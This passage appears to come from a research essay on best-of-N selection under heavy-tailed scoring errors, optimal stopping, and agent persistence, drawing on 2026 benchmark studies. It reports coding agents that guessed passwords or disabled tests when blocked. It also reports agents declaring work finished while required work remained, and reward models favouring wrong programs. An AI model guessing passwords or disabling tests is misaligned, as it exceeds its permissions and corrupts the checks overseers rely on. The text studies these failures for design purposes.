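If errors in the score follow a standard normal distribution, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as one of 10, so an answer that scores 10 is almost certainly right. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an error of 99 is hardly more likely than one of 100, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence that the answer is right.

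Best-of-N sampling selects for these extreme scores. With 64 answers, the highest-scoring answer comes from the top 1% of the score distribution about half the time. The next table shows how often the highest-scoring answer is correct.

| Answers sampled | Normal error | Laplace error | Student t error, tail index 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 84% | 73% | 73% |
| 100 | 94% | 73% | 66% |
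| 1,000 | 97% | 73% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 73% | 54% |

With the heavy-tailed error, the best number of answers to sample is 11. Beyond that, more sampling lowers the true quality of the top-scoring answer towards that of a random answer, even though the top score keeps rising. Gui and colleagues calculate that the best number is about 5 for a tail index of 1 and 22 to 24 for a tail index of 5. Tripling the scale of the errors hardly changes these numbers.

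When errors are normally distributed, sampling more answers always helps, but further gains soon become expensive. Going from 100 answers to 1,000 raises the chance of a right answer by about 3 percentage points, so the extra 900 are worthwhile only if a right answer is worth at least 26,000 times the cost of sampling each answer. If quality varies continuously up to a limit, halving the gap between the chosen answer's quality and that limit requires raising the number of answers to roughly its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

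Normal errors stop being safe if they vary more for wrong answers than for right ones. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones. An answer that scores 2 is then right 67% of the time, but one that scores 5 is right only 1.5% of the time. The highest-scoring answer in a large enough sample is almost always wrong, so picking it is worse than choosing at random.

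Gui and colleagues also looked for declines in real data. They took 13 reward models and five tasks from a public collection with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code, the highest-scoring eighth of the answers was worse than average. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, choosing an answer at random was better than choosing the one with the highest score.

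Heavy-tailed errors alone can't explain the last three cases, because independent errors can at worst make the selected answer no better than average. These reward models must have given some wrong programs especially high scores. The failures were rare, but a test with 32 answers can't rule out a decline at 1,000. A fault that affects only the top thousandth of scores has almost no effect until N is in the hundreds.

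### Comparing the tail of the payoff with the tail of the error

Gui and colleagues assume that quality has an upper limit. Without that limit, the real value of a find and the error in its score can both be enormous. When both have power-law tails, a very high score usually comes from just one of them, more likely the one with the heavier tail.

The next table adds an independent Pareto error to a Pareto-distributed value. All figures are approximate.

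| Tail index of value | Tail index of error | Chance that a score above 100 reflects a large value | Same for a score above 10,000 | Average value if the score is above 100 | Average value if the score is above 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 2 | 91% | 99% | 270 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 9% | 1% | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1.7 | 1.5 |

In the top row, the value has the heavier tail, so higher scores are more trustworthy. Extreme results at Bing were informative for the same reason, as the effects were heavy-tailed and the measurement errors were roughly normal.

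In the other two rows, the error has the heavier tail, so most very high scores are mistakes. But in the middle row, the average value still rises with the score, because the few real successes are so large. In the bottom row, the average value falls back to 1.5, the average of all finds. With power-law tails, this return to the average happens only if the value's tail index exceeds the error's by more than 1. If the difference is smaller, an agent may reasonably keep searching for high scores, but it should expect most of them to be wrong.

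An agent that treats scores as payoffs can also search far too long. Suppose that real values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each draw costs 0.01. An agent that could see the values would use a threshold of 1.94 and stop after 38 draws on average. If the agent sees only scores with a Pareto error of index 1.5, it will calculate a threshold of about 40,000. It will then make about 8 million draws and stop at a score that is almost certainly high because of error.

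### Whether agents stop too early or too late

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how long agents persist, and the results are mixed. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed recorded runs on two sets of programming and research-engineering tasks, AutoLab and FrontierSWE. On AutoLab, the agent ended 66% of runs itself, typically after 32% of the available time. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended early, typically after 53%. When other runs of the same model on the same task had similar scores but continued, they gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

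The agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not the submission had improved their score. Restarting agents whenever they quit and keeping the best result added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE.

Restarting runs that had merely stopped improving did not help. On AutoLab, even after an agent had spent 30% of its time without improving, continuing beat a fresh start by 6.2 points. A classical argument favors restarting when the time to success is heavy-tailed, because a long wait may be a sign of a bad start. But a restart also discards the work already done.

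Agents also quit early on other kinds of work. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that handle cases on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. Models differ widely, however. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), which asks agents to build whole software projects, Qwen3-Thinking ended 49% of tasks too early and Claude Sonnet 4 ended none too early.

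Agents often continue too long when something blocks their work. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks that they could not complete without outside help, for example because they had no permission to edit a file. In 98.6% of runs, the agent saw enough evidence to know this, on average within about eight steps. Yet a third of the runs continued to the 80-step limit, and in some runs the agent guessed passwords or disabled tests.

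In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with search tools. When a tool stopped returning anything relevant, the agents called its results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions at that point, although it got 114 right when the experimenters forced it to answer.

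Both patterns may occur because agents tend to stop when they have something to hand in, rather than when further work is no longer worthwhile. The evidence is still limited. The AutoLab runs used models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are no longer the strongest available. None of these studies tested a search with unlimited payoffs, so they can't show how agents behave when a rare find could be worth more than everything else combined.

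### What a designer has to specify

A budget works best when the software running the agent enforces it. Zhang and colleagues gave some agents a limit of eight actions, and the smaller models usually answered only on the last one. When the limit doubled to 16, they waited longer but didn't answer more questions correctly. Writing a stopping rule into the instructions worked only partly. When the tool was broken, every model did better with software that made it answer after five useless results in a row.

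Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. Chen and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking a human for help, which reduced the share of runs that used up the budget from 34% to 6.7%. One of the weaker models rarely used the tool, and a few agents asked for help with problems that would have gone away by themselves.

The designer also has to choose a cap or a target. Kalayci and colleagues offer a version of their rule that stops at a chosen quality level, so the user doesn't have to put a price on each answer. Zheng and colleagues instead set the level from other models' results on the same task. Their controller uses a run's distance from that level to estimate the expected gain, and stops the run when that gain no longer justifies the time. At half the usual time budget, the controller beat the best simple rules by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE. The maximum possible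 score was a less useful guide, especially on FrontierSWE, where most runs ended far below it. In a search like the one for high-rank curves, the designer has neither a maximum nor a reliable level to aim for.

A prior on difficulty determines how much a failure should count. Suppose a working search tool returns a useless result half the time, and a broken one always does. After five useless results, an agent that started with a 50% belief that the tool was broken should be 97% sure. An agent that started at 10% should be 78% sure, and a few more searches may be worthwhile. For open problems, the prior also has to separate difficulty from impossibility, because a larger prize justifies far more extra work on a problem that may just take a long time to solve than on one that may be impossible.

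Extreme finds need an independent check. When values have a tail index of 2 and errors have a tail index of 1.5, a score above 100 reflects a large value only 9% of the time. If a second scorer with independent errors also scores the find above 100, the chance that its value is large rises to about 99%. If the second scorer makes the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 9%.
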